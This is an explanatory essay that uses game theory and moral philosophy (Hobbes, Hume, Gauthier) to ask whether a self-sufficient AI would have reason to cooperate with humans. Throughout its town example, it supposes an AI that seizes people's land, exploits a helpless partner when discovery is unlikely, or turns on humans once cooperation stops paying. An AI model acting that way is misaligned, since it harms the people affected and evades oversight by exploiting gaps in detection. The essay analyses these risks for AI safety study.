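# Would an AI that does not need humans have reason to cooperate with them?

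## What exactly is being asked?

The question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do without human labour would have a reason to deal decently with people. Cooperation is often in each party's own interest. A supplier delivers on time because the customer can go elsewhere, and a state honours a treaty partly because the other signatories can retaliate. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has many explanations of this kind, and they all assume that each party can affect how well the other does. That assumption might not hold for such an AI, because people could offer it little that it could not get for itself, and perhaps could do little to stop it. The question belongs to AI safety, but it is also a version of an older one in moral philosophy, about what the strong owe to those who can give them nothing in return.

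Some writers are hopeful, for different reasons, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) discusses several of them. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid work even if AI outperforms them at every task. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate however intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals. Geoffrey Hinton, also a computer scientist, thinks the outcome depends on whether AI cares about people as a mother cares for her baby. Mohseni agrees with Hinton.

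### The town and its neighbour

An imaginary case helps to distinguish the terms. An AI runs its own mines, power stations and chip factories, using robots for the physical work. A town of a few thousand people lies beside its plant, on flat, sunny land where the AI could put solar panels. The AI needs nothing that the townspeople make or do. Nobody has given it any goal that concerns them.

The AI in this story resembles those described in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). The paper proposes a milestone at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years, though today's systems still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. In an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she described the idea as a test. If all humans died of a plague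 one day, the AI systems would have to maintain themselves, repair what broke, keep the power plants running and mine the materials they needed to expand.

The present question needs a stricter test, because a self-sufficient AI might still do better with people than without them, just as a farmer who could live off the farm may do much better with a market nearby. An *independent AI* is one that would reach its goals as well without any human contribution as with it. Mohseni measures this with θ, the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps when humans stop contributing. θ ranges from 0, for an AI that depends on humans entirely, to 1, for an independent AI. An AI with θ = 0.7 might pass Cotra's plague test and still lose 30% of its output without people. The town's neighbour, by stipulation, has θ = 1.

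### Goals, reasons and payoffs

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves an end the agent already has. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. This AI has an instrumental reason to dig copper and generate power. People have instrumental reasons too. *Instrumental Rationality* (Way) points out that a person who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes. Someone with no wish to give up doesn't have that reason to stop buying them, though they may have others.

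Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A very intelligent machine could apply that skill to calculating digits of pi, however silly that goal may look, as well as to curing disease. Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has an inner life. Mohseni, for example, uses the word "preferences" only as a summary of what a system reliably does.

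A *payoff* is a number that records how good an outcome is for an agent, by that agent's own values. It need not stand for money, comfort or survival. The pi-calculating AI's payoff is the number of digits it calculates. A charity's might be the number of children it vaccinates, and two charities with different causes can obstruct each other as much as two selfish people can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that in this game, agents who rationally pursue goals of any kind, selfish or not, may all end up with less than they could have had.

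### One exchange, played once

That game can be set in the town at an earlier date, when the AI still needed the town's technicians and the town needed the AI's electricity. Each side must choose whether to deliver without knowing the other's choice, and they will deal with each other only once. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Town delivers | Town withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **AI delivers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
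| **AI withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the town delivers, the AI gets 5 by withholding and 3 by delivering. If the town withholds, the AI gets 1 by withholding and 0 by delivering. Withholding is better for the AI either way (game theorists say that it *dominates*), and the same is true for the town. So both withhold and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the *one-shot prisoner's dilemma*. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, from best to worst: cheating a partner who delivers, mutual delivery, mutual withholding, and delivering to a cheat.

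Payoffs include everything an agent values, so a change in its values can change the game. Suppose the numbers in the table are material results, and the AI's payoff is its own result plus some fraction *w* of the town's. When the town delivers, the AI gets 3 + 3*w* by delivering and 5 by withholding, so it prefers to deliver if *w* is above two thirds. When the town withholds, the AI gets 5*w* by delivering and 1 + *w* by withholding, so it prefers to deliver if *w* is above one quarter. An AI that valued the town's good at three quarters of its own would therefore deliver whatever the town did, and would not face a dilemma.

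The dilemma also disappears when the AI stops needing the town, with a worse result for the town. Suppose the AI still gives something up to send electricity, but the technicians now bring it nothing. The AI is then worse off if both sides deliver than if both withhold. In the ordinary dilemma, a contract or a promise might recover a gain that both sides are missing, but here the AI has no gain to recover.

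Playing only once matters too. Parties who expect to meet again can reward or punish each other's last move, so repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later counts as 2.43. A low δ can represent either impatience or a chance that the relationship will end, and the mathematician John Nash noted as early as the 1950s that the two readings are equivalent. An AI that expects to be finished with the town next year therefore has a low δ towards it, even if it is very patient about pi.

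### Needing, overpowering, hurting

People often call a very capable AI "powerful" without specifying over whom. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that saying a person or group has power is empty unless one says over whom, because power belongs to a relation rather than to a person. He defined A's power over B as B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and decreases with how easily B can reach those goals elsewhere.

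We can measure an agent's *dependence* on another party by how much worse the agent would do without what that party supplies. While only the town's technicians could repair the chip factory, they had leverage over the AI, even though it could have destroyed their houses in an afternoon.

Emerson meant his notion of dependence to cover most forms of power, but some of those forms are better kept separate when discussing an AI that needs nobody. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling (1966), writing about states and armies, distinguished taking something by brute force from using the power to hurt to make someone give it up. Force is enough only where the other side's collaboration is unnecessary. An AI strong enough to seize the town's land could do so against everyone's wishes, but it would still need a technician for skilled work, and would have to pay for that work or threaten the technician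 to get it.

An AI that does not need humans can still be vulnerable to them. The townspeople might be unable to stop the AI's machines but still able to cut a transmission line. Schelling observed that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but one side's ability to hurt the other does not cancel the other's ability to hurt back. He added that a threat works only if the victim can avoid the harm by complying. If the townspeople meant to cut the line whatever the AI did, they would give it no reason to leave their fields alone, and some reason to act against them first.

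*Leverage* here means the weaker party's ability to worsen the stronger one's prospects, either by withholding something or by doing damage. Mohseni's model represents the first as 1 − θ, the fraction of its productivity that the AI would lose without humans. The second is γ, the output the AI would lose if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources at full productivity. If θ = 1 and γ is above zero, the AI doesn't need humans, but they can still harm it. Because γ is a fraction, it can shrink even when the damage stays the same. If sabotage would reduce the AI's output by 5 units out of a possible 100, γ is 5 per cent. If the AI then grew tenfold and the saboteurs became no more capable, γ would fall to 0.5 per cent.

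### Cooperating, leaving alone, acting ethically

In game theory, calling an act "cooperation" does not mean that it is morally good. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the cooperators are two bank robbers who keep silent to protect each other. A deal can also be unjust even when both sides agree to it and gain from it. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper returns the victim unharmed once the family pays the ransom. The family prefers this to not paying, and the kidnapper prefers to have the money.

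Mohseni states the general point with two benchmarks. The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if bargaining fails, and the *no-interaction baseline* is what each would have had without the other. Suppose life in the town was worth 10 before the AI arrived and would be worth 2 after a fight. The AI offers to take half the fields and leave the townspeople a life worth 5. They accept because 5 is better than 2. The deal is peaceful and both sides keep it, but the town is half as well off as if the AI had never existed. Mohseni concedes that a bargain could beat the no-interaction baseline and still be unjust, because a standard of fair division might condemn one that left the town at 11 and gave the AI everything else.

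An agent with no reason to cooperate may also keep away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dilemma with a third move, opting out, which gives both players a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. With the numbers above, it might be 2. Mutual withholding is then no longer stable, because either side would rather leave with 2 than stay for 1. But in that game, either player can opt out without the other's consent. The town can't opt out if the AI wants its land, so the AI decides whether the two live apart in peace.

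An AI that does not need humans might well leave them in peace. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, they keep what they had before. An AI has a reason to harm people only if they have something it could use or they endanger it. Bostrom argues that people will often have something it could use, because land, energy and matter are useful for almost any final goal. An AI that calculates pi, for example, can always use more computers. In the town, the solar panels give the AI a motive even without malice. The strength of that motive depends on the alternatives. If empty desert would do as well, the AI gains little by evicting anyone. Showing that an AI has no reason to trade with people therefore doesn't show that it has a reason to dispossess them.

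Acting ethically may require more of an AI than either trading with people or leaving them alone. If people refuse to sell their land, the AI might have to accept their refusal, even if it could take the land without paying. It might also have to hold back a flood when it could do so with little effort, whereas an agent committed only to leaving people alone would not intervene.

### Three questions in one

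**Would such an AI gain by cooperating?** The AI's payoffs here must exclude any concern for people, because including it would make the answer trivial. The answer then depends on leverage, how much the AI discounts future payoffs, and whether anyone else is watching. A favourable answer would hold only as long as those circumstances lasted. For example, Bostrom's pi-calculator cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits, and turns on them as soon as it expects more digits from destroying them.

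**Would it have any other reason to treat people well?** Philosophers disagree about where reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the dispute with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He ought to press it if reasons come from the agent's own desires, as desire-based theories hold, but presumably not if they come from what is worth wanting, as value-based theories hold. If desire-based theories are right, the AI has a reason to spare the town only if doing so serves something it already wants, which could include the townspeople's welfare. If they are wrong, it might have a reason to spare them whatever it wanted. Kant held that rationality alone supplies such a reason.

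**Would it act on that reason?** Bostrom allows, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully grasped them would be moved to act on them. Even then, an AI could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp those facts. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and that skill is what makes an agent dangerous or useful to its neighbours. So the AI might put up the panels on the town's land despite having a conclusive reason not to. It might also leave the land alone because it cared about the people living there, without any view on whether reason required it.

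## Why does reputation make cooperation pay?

An agent that cheats gains at once and loses only later, if others treat it worse because of what it did. The AI and the town had only a single exchange, so neither could be treated worse later for withholding, and both withheld. If they expect to meet again, or if others hear how one of them behaved, a cheater stands to lose later. An agent's *reputation* is what others believe about its past conduct and use in deciding how to treat it. In the simplest case, only the partner needs to remember that conduct.

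### The same partner every month

In this version, the AI and the town still need each other, and they make the exchange every month. The payoffs are the same as before. Game theorists label them R (the reward when both deliver, 3), P (the punishment when both withhold, 1), T (the temptation to cheat, 5) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0).

Suppose also that the town follows a rule that game theorists call *grim trigger*. It delivers until the AI first withholds, and after that it never delivers again. If the AI delivers every month, it gets R each time. The whole stream, discounted by δ each month, is worth

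R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If the AI withholds this month, it gets T once and then P for ever, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Delivering is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The AI gains 2 now by cheating and loses 2 in every later month. When δ is 0.5, all the later months together count as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss balance. When δ is 0.9, delivering is worth 30 and cheating only 14. When δ is 0.3, cheating is worth about 5.4 and delivering about 4.3. The AI faces the same comparison every month, so if δ is above 0.5, it never does better by cheating.

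Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, a survey of how cooperation evolves, derive the same threshold with δ read as the chance of another round. In its simpler form, if the helper gives up c and the other side gains b, the chance of another round must exceed c/b. They warn that an agent which also cares less about distant payoffs will cooperate less readily, since the two effects multiply. If there is a 70% chance of another month and the AI values next month's payoff at 70% of this month's, its effective δ is 0.49, just below the threshold.

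### Which bargain?

Grim trigger shows that cooperation can hold between two self-interested parties, but many other arrangements can hold too. The *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes which ones. If a pattern of moves gives each player a higher average payoff than it could secure if the others did their worst to it, sufficiently patient players can sustain those payoffs in *equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by departing from the pattern on its own.

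In the monthly exchange, either side can secure 1 by always withholding. So any achievable pair of averages above 1 can be sustained, including some very unequal ones. Suppose the town delivers every month and the AI delivers every other month, so the AI averages 4 and the town 1.5. If both sides would respond to any break in this pattern by withholding from then on, neither gains by breaking it when δ is 0.85 or higher. The town accepts this unequal exchange because its alternative is 1, but it would leave if it could get 2 by dealing with somebody else.

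According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is an equilibrium for every possible frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always, so the theorem doesn't predict what two parties will do. Custom, bargaining or the order in which they move might determine which pattern the parties settle on, but the mathematics doesn't favour a fair one. This matters for Hobbes and David Gauthier, who tried to ground moral rules in the gains from cooperation.

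### Axelrod's tournaments

A strategy that does well against one opponent can do badly against another, so the political scientist Robert Axelrod compared strategies by experiment. In 1979 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Nowak and Sigmund recount that he received 14 entries and that the simplest, *tit for tat*, won. Tit for tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 entries, and tit for tat won again.

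Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives an opponent that returns to cooperating, and other programs can easily predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places.

Later work lowered tit for tat's standing. Axelrod's programs made no mistakes, and tit for tat does badly when players make them, because it copies them. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of making the wrong move, a single mistake sets off a long run of alternating defections. With these payoffs, they average 2.25 a round over a long game, the same as two players who choose by coin toss, whereas they would get 3 if they made no mistakes. A more generous version, which forgives a quarter of defections, does better. In a tournament held for the twentieth anniversary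 of Axelrod's book, with rules close to his, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

The case for retaliation has held up better than the case for tit for tat itself, because strategies that never retaliate get exploited. One successful rule is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a 1 or a 0. Two players who follow this rule soon recover from a mistake. But if one of them accidentally defects against an opponent that always cooperates, that player earns 5 and, because 5 counts as a win, keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperation was similarly vulnerable in Nowak and Sigmund's computer simulations of evolving strategies. Reciprocating populations grew more and more forgiving until almost everyone cooperated unconditionally, and then defectors took over.

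### Reputation among strangers

Many people behave well towards partners they will never see again. The owner of a motorway hotel may expect a guest never to return, but the guest can write a review. Biologists call it *indirect reciprocity* when others reward or punish an agent for what it did to somebody else, which doesn't require the same two individuals to meet twice. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, a good public standing can be valuable in later dealings with third parties.

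Nowak and Sigmund describe a simple model that they first published in 1998. Individuals meet at random, one as a possible donor and the other as a possible recipient, and no pair meets twice. Each individual starts life with a score of zero. The score goes up when they help and down when they refuse. Some donors help only recipients whose score is high enough. Cooperation of this kind can evolve if

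**p > c/b**,

where p is the chance of knowing another individual's score, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient.

A simplified case shows where the condition comes from. Suppose an agent will need help once in the future, and donors who don't know its record will help it. If it has helped others, it will certainly get help, but if it has refused, it will get help only if the donor doesn't know, which has probability 1 − p. By refusing, the agent therefore saves c but loses p × b on average, so it does better by helping when p × b is larger than c.

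*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski put 80 Swiss students into groups of ten, gave them pseudonyms and told them that the person they helped would have no chance to repay them. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and brought the receiver 4, so c/b was 0.5. Every donor could see all the receiver's earlier choices, so p was 1, well above the threshold. If only 30% of donors had known the record, refusing would have saved 2 francs at an average cost of 1.20, and a self-interested student would have kept the money. With 80% knowing, the average cost would have been 3.20 francs, more than the 2 saved.

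The condition p > c/b resembles the condition for a single partner, except that p is the chance of being known rather than the chance of meeting again. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* uses a different model and reports results consistent with this condition. However, both conditions come from models in which everyone is in the same position. In the scoring model, each individual is sometimes a donor and sometimes a recipient, and needs help as much as anyone else.

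### When one side is much stronger

Now let the parties differ. A strong agent deals with a weaker partner and gets v a round while it cooperates. It can exploit the partner at any time, which brings it a single extra gain of g. The partner then stops cooperating, and the strong agent gets w a round from then on. (Earlier, *w* stood for the weight that an AI gave to the town's results. From here on it means this later payoff.)

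Cooperating for ever is worth v + δv/(1 − δ). Exploiting now is worth v + g + δw/(1 − δ). Subtract one from the other, and cooperation pays only if

**δ(v − w)/(1 − δ) ≥ g**.

The left side is everything the agent would lose later, and the right side is what it would gain now. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is a special case with v = 3, g = 2 and w = 1, where the threshold is again 0.5.

Let v = 5 and g = 4. The table varies only how well the strong agent does after the partner is gone. In the last column, δ is purely the probability of another round, so the expected number of rounds, including the current one, is 1/(1 − δ).

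| Later payoff, w | Loss per round, v − w | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays | Expected rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 41 |
| 5 | 0 | none | no number is enough |

The gap v − w measures how much the strong agent depends on the partner. As the gap shrinks, the agent must be more patient, or more certain of future dealings, before cooperating is rational. Patience only adds weight to later losses, and at w = 5 there are none, so the left side of the inequality is zero whatever δ is. Cooperating is then irrational for any agent that could gain even slightly by exploiting.

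Patience can even work against the partner. In the calculation, g is a one-off gain, like emptying the town's warehouse. If the AI instead took the town's fields and put solar panels on them, it would keep benefiting every month, and its later payoff might be 6, more than it got by cooperating. A more patient AI would then have a stronger reason to take the fields than an impatient one.

The inequality does not include the partner's payoffs. If the town got 10 a round from the AI's electricity and faced ruin without it, the townspeople would have a very good reason to keep their side of the bargain, but this would not strengthen the AI's reason to keep its own.

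The threat of damage, like dependence, can give an AI an instrumental reason to cooperate. Suppose the AI needs nothing from the town and would go on getting 5 a round after exploiting it, but the townspeople would respond by repeatedly cutting a transmission line. If this reduced the AI's payoff by 2 a round, its later payoff would be 3, and cooperation would be in its interest when δ is at least 0.67. This holds only if the townspeople leave the line alone while the AI treats them well.

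### Adding onlookers

Cooperation can be rational even between parties who do not depend on each other. The owner of the motorway hotel has reason to treat a guest well even though that guest may never return, because the owner depends on future guests, who will read this guest's review.

Onlookers fit into the inequality easily. Let L be what the strong agent would lose each round if all of them stopped dealing with it, and let p be the chance that they learn of the exploitation and act on it. Cooperation then pays if

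**δ[(v − w) + pL]/(1 − δ) ≥ g**.

If an AI would lose nothing when one town stopped cooperating, so that v and w are both 5, that town alone gives it no reason to forgo a gain of 4. But suppose the AI also gets 1 a round from each of three neighbouring towns, and all three would withdraw if they found out that it had taken the gain. The AI can then have reason to cooperate with the first town, even if that town is helpless. If the neighbours are certain to find out, the AI stands to lose 3 a round, and cooperating with the first town is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.57. The threshold rises to 0.73 if the chance that they find out is one half, and to 0.93 if it is one in ten.

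The slogan about mutual dependence is therefore too strong. The dependence need not be mutual, because only the strong agent's own losses affect its reason to cooperate, and the agent need not depend on the party it might exploit. A self-interested agent has a reason to forgo a gain from exploiting its partner only if it depends on, or is vulnerable to, someone who responds to how it treats that partner. That could be the partner, a customer, a court or a rival. Whether anyone could have this kind of influence over a very capable AI is a separate question. If nobody can, both terms in the brackets are zero, and even a perfect reputation is worth nothing to the agent.

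### What has to be in place

Reputation makes cooperation pay only if others find out how an agent behaves. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models a society with public interactions, which others are likely to observe and which always affect reputation, and private ones, which affect it only occasionally. An agent that can tell which kind it is in has less reason to behave well in private. With the three neighbouring towns and a δ of 0.9, the AI would gain by exploiting the first town whenever the chance of discovery was below about 15%. Even a high average rate of detection would not protect the town if the AI could choose a time when discovery was unlikely.

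**Others must also remember what an agent did and know which agent did it.** According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on individual memories, while indirect reciprocity needs a collective memory. People build that collective memory through gossip, and Nowak and Sigmund suspect that indirect reciprocity evolved together with language, since it helps to have names for people and to hear what others think of them. An agent that could return under a new name would leave its record behind. False reports weaken the incentive too, because honesty protects agents less if unfounded rumours can still drive away their partners.

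**The end must be uncertain.** Suppose both sides know that there will be exactly ten exchanges. In the tenth, neither has a future to protect, so both withhold. Both can foresee this, so they also withhold in the ninth, since cooperating then can't earn them anything in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it doesn't always require a known last exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Becker and Cudd that it can start at any point where both sides can calculate that the chance of further dealings has become, and will stay, too small to outweigh the gain from cheating.

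In long games with a known length, people behave much as they do in games without one until the last few rounds, so the argument that they will defect from the start describes them poorly. That argument requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, and sure that the other is sure, and so on. A slight suspicion that the other side might reciprocate out of habit can make it rational to cooperate for most of the game. This offers the weak party only limited reassurance, because the strong one may not have any such suspicion.

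**The threatened response must be one that somebody would actually carry out.** Grim trigger meets this condition in the ordinary dilemma. Once the town expects the AI to withhold, the town gets 1 by withholding and 0 by delivering, so carrying out the threat is its best move. But an onlooker, such as a neighbouring town, gives up its own profitable trade with the AI if it withdraws. It loses less if it can trade with someone else. In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, individuals live in groups of 100 and can turn down a partner with a bad record while they look for another. A neighbour with no other source of electricity can't do that as easily.

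Onlookers might also withdraw for fear of being next, depending on what the exploitation reveals about the AI. If it robbed a town that could have hurt it, the neighbours have learned that it is reckless or impatient, and they should worry. But if the town was powerless against it, neighbours that can hurt the AI may conclude that they are safe and keep trading.

A social norm could give neighbours another motive to stop supplying the exploiter. Under the rule that Nowak and Sigmund call *judging*, anyone who helps a partner with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, so a neighbour that kept supplying the exploiter would be worse off in its dealings with everyone else. Judging is one of only eight strategies, out of 4,096, that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found to be both cooperative and stable under certain conditions. Simple scoring is not among them, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect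 reciprocity* notes that it fails to stabilise cooperation when people sometimes make mistakes. Under simple scoring, a donor who refuses to help a cheat loses as many points as one who refuses to help an honest person. Judging removes that penalty, but it gives a neighbour a reason to stop supplying the exploiter only if the neighbour needs a good reputation with the others.

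## What do theories of morality as mutual advantage say about those with nothing to offer?

Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from incentives like these. On a *mutual-advantage theory*, moral rules are those that self-interested agents would each gain from accepting. Such a theory gives people a reason to be moral that appeals only to what they already want. That reason may not apply to someone who could break the rules and get away with it. The theory may also leave out people from whom others have nothing to gain.

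### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes discusses the successful rule-breaker in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He defines injustice as the breaking of a covenant, or binding agreement. A character called the Foole accepts this definition but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since each man has reason to look after his own good. The Foole's best case is a prize so great that the winner can ignore other people's blame and power. An heir who kills the king and takes the throne might be in that position.

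Hobbes considers cases where the other party has already done its part, or where some power can enforce the agreement. If neither side has any assurance that the other will perform, he thinks there is no valid covenant to break. Where there is one, he argues that breaking it is against reason even if it happens to turn out well, because the man who breaks it can expect his action to destroy him. Nobody can survive by his own strength without confederates. If a man declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, a society will admit or keep him only by mistake, which he can't count on. Hobbes treats the seizure of a throne in the same way. The attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds, it teaches others to try the same thing.

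This reply assumes that the Foole lets other people know what he thinks and that he needs them. If a man could live safely without confederates, he would not fear exclusion. Hobbes did not believe that such men existed. He tells each person to acknowledge others as equals by nature, and adds that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. That gives the strong a reason to grant equality to anyone whose refusal would mean war, but no reason to grant it to people too weak to fight.

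The rest of the chapter doesn't offer the weak much either. Hobbes says that no action can be unjust where there has been no covenant, so a person with whom nobody needed to make a covenant can't suffer injustice in his sense. A sovereign might still protect that person by law. Another of Hobbes's laws of nature forbids a man to keep things that he doesn't need and others do. But his reason for that law is that hoarding leads to war, and this reason doesn't apply when the people in need are too weak to fight.

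### Hume's knave and his weak creatures

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave", who is a cleverer cheat than the Foole because he keeps quiet. The knave agrees that society needs rules of property and that honesty is a good general policy. He follows the rules in public but makes exceptions when he can profit secretly. He might be a club treasurer who keeps honest books for twenty years and once pockets a sum that nobody could trace, without ruining the club or his reputation.

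Hume admits that it would be "a little difficult" to find an answer that would satisfy this man. He points out that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation often meet a temptation too large for them, get caught, and lose everyone's trust for good. But a sufficiently careful knave can ignore this warning. Hume also answers that an honest person finds treachery repellent and enjoys looking back on a decent life. The successful knave has therefore given up something precious for "worthless toys and gewgaws". That may well be true of most people, but the knave loses this enjoyment only if he is capable of it. Hume concedes that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

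The knave lives among people who could punish him if they knew what he had done. But earlier in the same book, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He says the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. In his view, they could have no rights or property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and our compassion would be their only protection.

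Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks justice exists only for its usefulness. Rules of property let people of roughly similar strength live together and keep what they produce. If one side could take what it liked from the other and never suffer for it, the rules would be useless to that side, and Hume thinks they would never arise. The creatures in this story may still be useful to us. They may own things we covet, and they can serve us, since Hume describes our relation to them as command on one side and obedience on the other. But they cannot make us suffer for taking what we want from them.

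In Hume's next case, no party is weak. Each human being has every faculty needed to survive and reproduce alone, and people have no dealings with one another. Hume thinks that such a solitary being would be incapable of justice, because mutual forbearance would serve no purpose, and that it would put itself ahead of every other being whenever it could. But he reaches the second conclusion partly by stipulating that each of these beings loves only itself. He makes no such stipulation in the case of the weak creatures, where humanity still restrains us.

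Hume says that our relation to animals is plainly like the one he imagines with the weak creatures. He also says that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America "tempted us to imagine" the same relation to them, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019), whose own theory of conventions follows Hume's, finds it hard to say how Hume could support this charge of injustice. Perhaps Hume meant that the settlers overestimated their superiority. But then whether they acted unjustly would depend on how well their victims could fight back, and a better-armed invader could have done the same things without injustice.

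Sugden also defends Hume by suggesting that "humanity but not justice" may not have meant "charity but not duty" to him, though readers tend to take it that way. Hume says in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that a rich man is morally obliged to share what he doesn't need with people in want, and that a father has a duty to care for his children. The law in his day required English parishes to support the destitute from local taxes. On Sugden's reading, obligations of humanity can be as strict as obligations of justice, but they arise from different feelings. We disapprove of a cruel father because we sympathise with the child, whereas we disapprove of a defaulting debtor, even one who owes money to a miser, because we see the value of the general rule.

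So Hume's theory does give the weak a moral claim to decent treatment, but that claim rests on the feelings of the strong. If the strong lose those feelings, they have no interest in keeping any rule that would protect the weak.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to show, without appealing to sympathy, that self-interested people can have reason to accept an impartial constraint on pursuing their own interests. This seems contradictory if being rational means doing as well for oneself as possible. Gauthier's answer starts from situations like the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where people would do better if they were able to restrain themselves.

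He compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for herself, given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a one-shot dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* is ready to keep to a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement with anyone she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by breaking it. She keeps her word even when nobody would ever learn that she had broken it, so she isn't just a straightforward maximiser protecting her reputation. But she defects against anyone she recognises as a cheat.

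If everyone's disposition is visible, constrained maximisers cooperate with one another, and no one cooperates with straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisers therefore do better, even if no two people ever meet twice. If dispositions were completely hidden, the knave would do best, since he would be treated like an honest person and could also cheat. Gauthier thinks that real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more reliably than by guessing, but not perfectly.

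How well must they read each other? Let exploiting a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual non-cooperation u′, and being exploited 0. Three probabilities matter:

- **r** is the probability that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximiser.
- **p** is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- **q** is the probability that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she fails to see what he is while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her.

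In any other encounter, both sides refuse to cooperate and get u′. A constrained maximiser therefore expects u′, plus a gain of u″ − u′ whenever she cooperates successfully, minus a loss of u′ whenever someone exploits her:

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser expects u′ plus an extra 1 − u′ whenever he finds a victim:

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Set the first expression above the second and rearrange, and constraint pays if

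**p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]**.

The first term on the right reflects the attraction of exploiting people and is always more than 1 because exploiting brings a greater benefit than cooperating. The second reflects the danger of being exploited and grows as honest people become rarer.

If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the right side is 2 + (1 − r)/r, which simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, p must therefore be more than three times q. Suppose constrained maximisers cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other (p) and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with cheats (q). The ratio is then 3.33, and they do slightly better than the cheats, averaging 0.411 against 0.400. If only one person in ten were constrained, the ratio would have to exceed 11, and people with the same skill at reading others would do better as cheats. Even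 if almost everyone is constrained, p must be more than twice q.

Gauthier can therefore give the sensible knave a reply that Hume could not, which is that even if he hides every act of cheating, his willingness to cheat may show, and he may lose partners because of it. But this works only if others can read him, and a knave who could fake an honest disposition well enough would do better than an honest person. Gauthier also has to show that it is rational to act on a disposition that it is rational to have. Derek Parfit's example of a robbery suggests otherwise. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, becoming someone who keeps agreements may be advantageous, yet it may be irrational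 to keep a particular agreement once the other side has performed. Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to choose. Critics who judge each act by its own results do not accept this.

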